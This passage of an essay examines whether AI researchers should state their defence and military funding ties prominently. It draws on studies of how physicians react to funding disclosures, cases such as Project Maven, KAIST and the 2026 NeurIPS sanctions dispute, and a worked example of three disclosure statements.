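The most relevant experiment on readers is a 2012 medical study by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. Of the 503 American internal medicine specialists they approached, 269 took part. Each doctor read three abstracts about imaginary drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, according to NEJM Clinician. The abstracts varied at random in the rigour of the trial (low, medium or high) and in the funding disclosure. Some named no funder, while others named either the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

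In the study by Kesselheim and colleagues, doctors recognised good methods but trusted company-funded trials less at every level of rigour. When an abstract named a drug company as the funder, the odds ratio (where 1 means no difference) was 0.68 for willingness to prescribe the drug and 0.71 for confidence in the results, compared with an abstract that named no funder. Compared with NIH funding, the odds ratio for willingness to prescribe was 0.52.

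If, for illustration, half of doctors would prescribe a drug after reading an abstract that named no funder, an odds ratio of 0.68 would reduce that share to about 40%. High rigour had a larger effect than funding. Its odds ratio against medium rigour was 3.07, which would raise a share of 50% to about 75%.

People disagreed about whether the doctors' scepticism was sensible. It concerned Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure", should be a primary determinant of its credibility (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). An editorial in the same journal also regretted the scepticism. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) took the doctors' side. The Incidental Economist thought it rational to discount company-funded trials if they do have more hidden faults, but pointed out that examples of bad conduct cannot establish how large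 the discount should be.

One weakness of the experiment is that the doctors had been told that the trials were imaginary and that the study was about funding disclosure. They probably attended more closely to the disclosures than they would at work.

Buffel du Vaure and colleagues avoided this problem. They took the abstracts of 75 real company-funded trials, all with favourable results, and produced three versions of each: one with no disclosure, one naming the funder, and one naming the funder and listing the authors' conflicts of interest. They then asked 354 French general practitioners to read one abstract each and rate their confidence in its conclusions from 0 to 10, without telling them what the study was about. Naming the funder raised the average rating by 0.2 points, and listing the conflicts as well lowered it by 0.4. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

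Disclosure may still have an effect. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues designed their study to detect a large one, and their results are consistent with a fall of up to 1.3 points when the abstract disclosed both funding and conflicts. But *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a trial with Dutch psychiatrists, also found no link between disclosing company funding and how reliable readers thought the results were. The psychiatrists were generally critical of the drug industry, but their ratings did not reflect this. Those with more scientific experience did find the trial they were rating less credible.

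Together, the studies suggest that a disclosure in an abstract has a modest effect on readers who are thinking about funding, and perhaps very little on those who are not. Supporters of prominent disclosure may therefore overestimate how much it helps readers, and opponents how much it harms authors.

The results may not apply well to defence ties. A drug company wants its drug to succeed, so doctors know which way its funding might bias a study. A defence ministry might want an evaluation to show that a model is accurate, because it has bought the model, or that it is unreliable, because it wants money for a replacement. If a disclosure names only the ministry, readers have to guess which result it might prefer. AI researchers may also react to a military funder for moral reasons that have little to do with accuracy, whereas few doctors object in principle to drug companies.

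### Whether late discovery costs more trust

The clearest cases of late discovery involve scientists who disguised where they worked. In *Picking flowers, making honey* (2018), Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated that China's armed forces had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities since 2007. Australia's defence department partly funds the institute, which is a material tie for a report about a rival's army. Most of the scientists appear to have been open about their institutions, but Joske found about two dozen new cases of people who were not.

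Some of them gave civilian-sounding affiliations. For example, staff of the Rocket Force University of Engineering, which trains officers for China's missile force, said they came from the "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology". A foreign co-author who looked up that name might have found published papers and concluded that it was an ordinary research institute. This is an extreme form of backgrounding, since the staff stated an affiliation but used a name that readers would not recognise.

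After such cases became public, universities and governments began to check Chinese partners more closely, and the loss of trust extended to many who had hidden nothing. The effect of concealment is hard to separate from that of the military tie, though, because relations between China and the West were getting worse anyway, and some universities would have ended the partnerships even if the partners had disclosed their military ties from the start.

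Google had a similar experience in 2018, when the public learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Coulter recalls that at least a dozen employees resigned and thousands signed a petition, and that Google eventually withdrew from the project. The employees objected to the work itself, so an earlier announcement might only have brought the protest forward, but an earlier protest would have given them a chance to influence the contract before Google signed it.

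KAIST, a leading South Korean university, drew a protest from AI researchers even though it had announced its defence tie. In February 2018 it opened a research centre on AI and national defence with Hanwha Systems, part of a group that made cluster munitions. A Korean newspaper reported that the centre would develop AI for weapons. In April, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organised an open letter in which more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries promised to boycott all of KAIST until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

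KAIST's president gave the assurance almost at once, saying that the university had no intention of developing such weapons, and KAIST described projects on logistics, navigation and pilot training. The researchers ended the boycott within days. The dispute was about what the centre would do, and KAIST could settle it quickly because the centre had only just opened. If the boycotters had discovered the centre after two years of secret work, they would probably have been much slower to accept the president's word. People who favour giving defence ties less prominence can reasonably object that openness led to the boycott, which also covered KAIST researchers who had nothing to do with the centre. But a clear statement of purpose in February might have prevented it.

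Publicity about a defence tie does not always reduce trust. Faculty's Andrew van der Lem said that people treated The Guardian's story as an advert. He told Coulter that they reacted with "Oh, a UK company is helping protect the UK? Well done." He was defending his own business, and people who disapproved had less reason to contact him, but potential defence customers plausibly liked what they read. For a company seeking such customers, prominent disclosure is also marketing, and some readers may trust its papers more than they should because an army uses its products.

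Van der Lem also said that no employee had walked out or threatened to quit over the defence work. Faculty had told its staff about the work and let them opt out, which is some evidence that early disclosure helps. But attitudes had changed by 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so comparing Faculty with Google is not a fair test of whether early disclosure helps.

### The case for backgrounding

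People who prefer not to state defence ties prominently can appeal to the principle behind anonymous review, that work should be judged on its content. A correct proof is still correct if an army paid for it. When the ties are prominent, readers may judge the researchers before the work, and some will stop reading.

The principle is right when readers have all the content. With the code, the data and an open model, they can ignore the authors' employer. They can't do so for an evaluation on secret images, because much of what they would need to judge it is missing. Anonymous reviewers have the same problem, which is a reason for chairs to ask questions on their behalf but doesn't justify hiding the tie from readers after review.

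A related worry is that readers will discount the paper too much. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, a 2020 report by Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives some idea of how common hostility to military work is. In its 2019 survey of 160 AI professionals at American companies, about a quarter felt negative about working on AI projects funded by the Department of Defense, and the rest were split about equally between positive and neutral. Respondents were more comfortable with humanitarian projects than with battlefield ones, and many of those with doubts were uneasy about how the department would use their work.

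The results do not suggest that most AI researchers would dismiss a paper because the Pentagon funded it. They suggest that a specific disclosure would serve authors better than a bare label, because respondents' reactions depended on how the work would be used. But the survey asked about taking part in military projects, not whether respondents would believe the results, and someone could refuse the work while trusting the people who do it. The sample was small and excluded academics and people outside the United States. The survey also predates the war in Ukraine, the use of language models in combat and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, any of which could have shifted opinion in either direction.

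Stating defence ties prominently can also put people at risk. If a byline names a Ukrainian engineer and her employer and says she works on drone guidance, Russia could use these details to target her. A Faculty employee who has opted out of defence projects could have their unrelated research labelled as military. These risks are good reasons to limit personal details, but they rarely justify hiding the tie. A paper can disclose that some authors work for a defence contractor without identifying which ones, and an organisation can publish under its own name when naming individuals would be dangerous.

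Stating defence ties prominently may also put off collaborators. A university whose rules forbid military research might have to turn down a joint paper with a declared military funder. Both groups would lose by that, but the university would presumably want to know. Playing down the tie to avoid this would mean gaining people's cooperation by withholding a fact they consider important, which is hard to defend.

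A stronger argument against stating defence ties prominently is that an adversary who sees several Army-funded papers on the same problem may infer what worries the Army. However, the Pentagon already publishes its general interests in thousands of funding calls, so naming the Army as a funder usually reveals little. Authors can name the funder and the broad purpose without identifying the system, the unit or the operational problem.

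### When a label decides who may take part

The strongest reason for authors not to state defence ties prominently is that others may use the statement to exclude them. NeurIPS came close to doing this in March 2026, when its new handbook barred submissions from sanctioned institutions and linked to a search tool for American sanctions. According to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*, this effectively excluded companies such as Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

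The tool covers several lists, one of which names companies, including Huawei and SMIC, that the US government links to China's military or surveillance industries. That list restricts investment in the companies but does not stop an American conference from publishing their papers. NeurIPS had therefore threatened to exclude authors partly because of an alleged military tie, regardless of what they had written and even though the law did not require it.

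The China Association for Science and Technology, a national federation of scientists and engineers, quickly accused the conference of introducing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*) and announced a boycott. Senior researchers resigned from their roles, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Some researchers outside China joined the protest. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) describes a computer scientist in Singapore who refused to review papers although she had no link to any listed institution.

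The organisers apologised on March 27, four days after releasing the handbook. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only "Specially Designated Nationals" (people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business) and anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes is affiliated with them. It explicitly allows submissions from institutions on the other lists.

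The NeurIPS dispute shows that a military label can put researchers' place at a conference at risk, although NeurIPS was not reacting to disclosures in papers and Huawei's researchers had not hidden where they worked. If conferences exclude authors who disclose military ties but accept those who obscure them, more authors will choose uninformative affiliation names like the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology. Conferences that want candid disclosure should promise not to reject a paper merely because it declares a military tie, unless the law requires them to.

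Pentagon-funded academics face a related problem, because officials check them for ties to China. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reported in April that the Pentagon would use AI to run these checks, after its inspector general found that two overseers were too few to vet 27,000 research awards. The Pentagon has to assess what each academic discloses about outside funding and affiliations. Writing a paper with a scientist based in China is not enough on its own to lose a grant.

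Critics fear that software will confuse harmless partnerships with dangerous ones. An AI safety study with a Chinese professor could look much like a secret transfer of technology if the program gets the date or nature of the partnership wrong. Academics have some reason to worry, because prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists during the first Trump administration's "China Initiative" and later dropped nearly all the charges. David Cattler, who until September 2025 ran the agency that screens people for security clearances, thinks such tools are useful for finding patterns but human analysts should assess context and intent.

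This could make researchers reluctant to disclose more than they must. But software and hurried officials are most likely to misread vague disclosures. "Collaboration with a Chinese university" could mean a single workshop in 2019 or a current military contract. Authors protect themselves better by giving dates and describing what each partner did.

### Three statements for one paper

Suppose four authors write a paper explaining why image classifiers mistake tractors for armoured vehicles. A defence ministry paid for the study and supplied 600 test images, which it will not release. Two authors work for an invented firm, Harrow Systems, that sells targeting software to the ministry. The ministry reviewed the draft and had 12 images removed.

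The authors could write a single line in the acknowledgements:

> We thank our partners for data and financial support.

They could instead put a full declaration before the references, in the style of FAccT's 2023 rules:

> The Ministry of Defence funded this study and supplied the test images. It had no role in the analysis, but it reviewed the manuscript and required the removal of 12 images for security reasons. Two authors work for Harrow Systems, which sells targeting software to the ministry and may use these results in its products. The other authors declare no competing interests.

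Or they could keep the full declaration and add a sentence at the end of the abstract:

> A defence ministry funded this study and supplied the images, and two authors work for a company that sells it targeting software.

| | Thanks to "partners" | Full declaration at the end | Full declaration and a sentence in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone who reads only the abstract learns about the tie | Nothing | Nothing | Who paid, and what the authors' employer sells |
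| What a careful reader can find out | That somebody helped | What the ministry controlled and how the firm may use the results | The same as from the full declaration |
| Chance that readers dismiss the paper unfairly | Very low | Low | Somewhat higher |
| Likely reaction if a journalist reports the tie | The authors hid it | The authors disclosed it, but not where most people would look | There is nothing to reveal |

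Thanking "partners" is the worst of the three options. It would probably break the disclosure rules of any of the conferences described above, and it hides the facts that a reader most needs. The full declaration is much better and would satisfy a strict conference, but many people will miss it because they will read only the abstract, or a summary of the abstract by someone else or an AI model.

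The sentence in the abstract is the best choice for this paper, because readers cannot check the results on the ministry's images and the firm has a specific use for them. It adds about 20 words and, unlike a heading such as "Military-funded research", tells readers that the ministry chose the images. Readers can then ask whether the same mistakes appear on other images. The authors could make readers less likely to discount the results unfairly by running the same test on a public set of images and reporting both results.

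The full declaration alone would be enough if the ministry had only given one author a general grant, the images were public and anyone could repeat the test. The tie might still be material, but readers could check the result without relying on the authors. A tie that is not material does not need to appear in the paper, and listing it among the employer's public defence contracts is enough.

Authors who state a defence tie prominently should do so from the first public version. A preprint is often the version that most people read, and those readers will not see a disclosure added six months later. During anonymous review, authors can leave the disclosure out of the submission and tell the chairs in confidence. Speakers should put it on their opening slide, since an audience cannot skip to the end of a talk to look for it.
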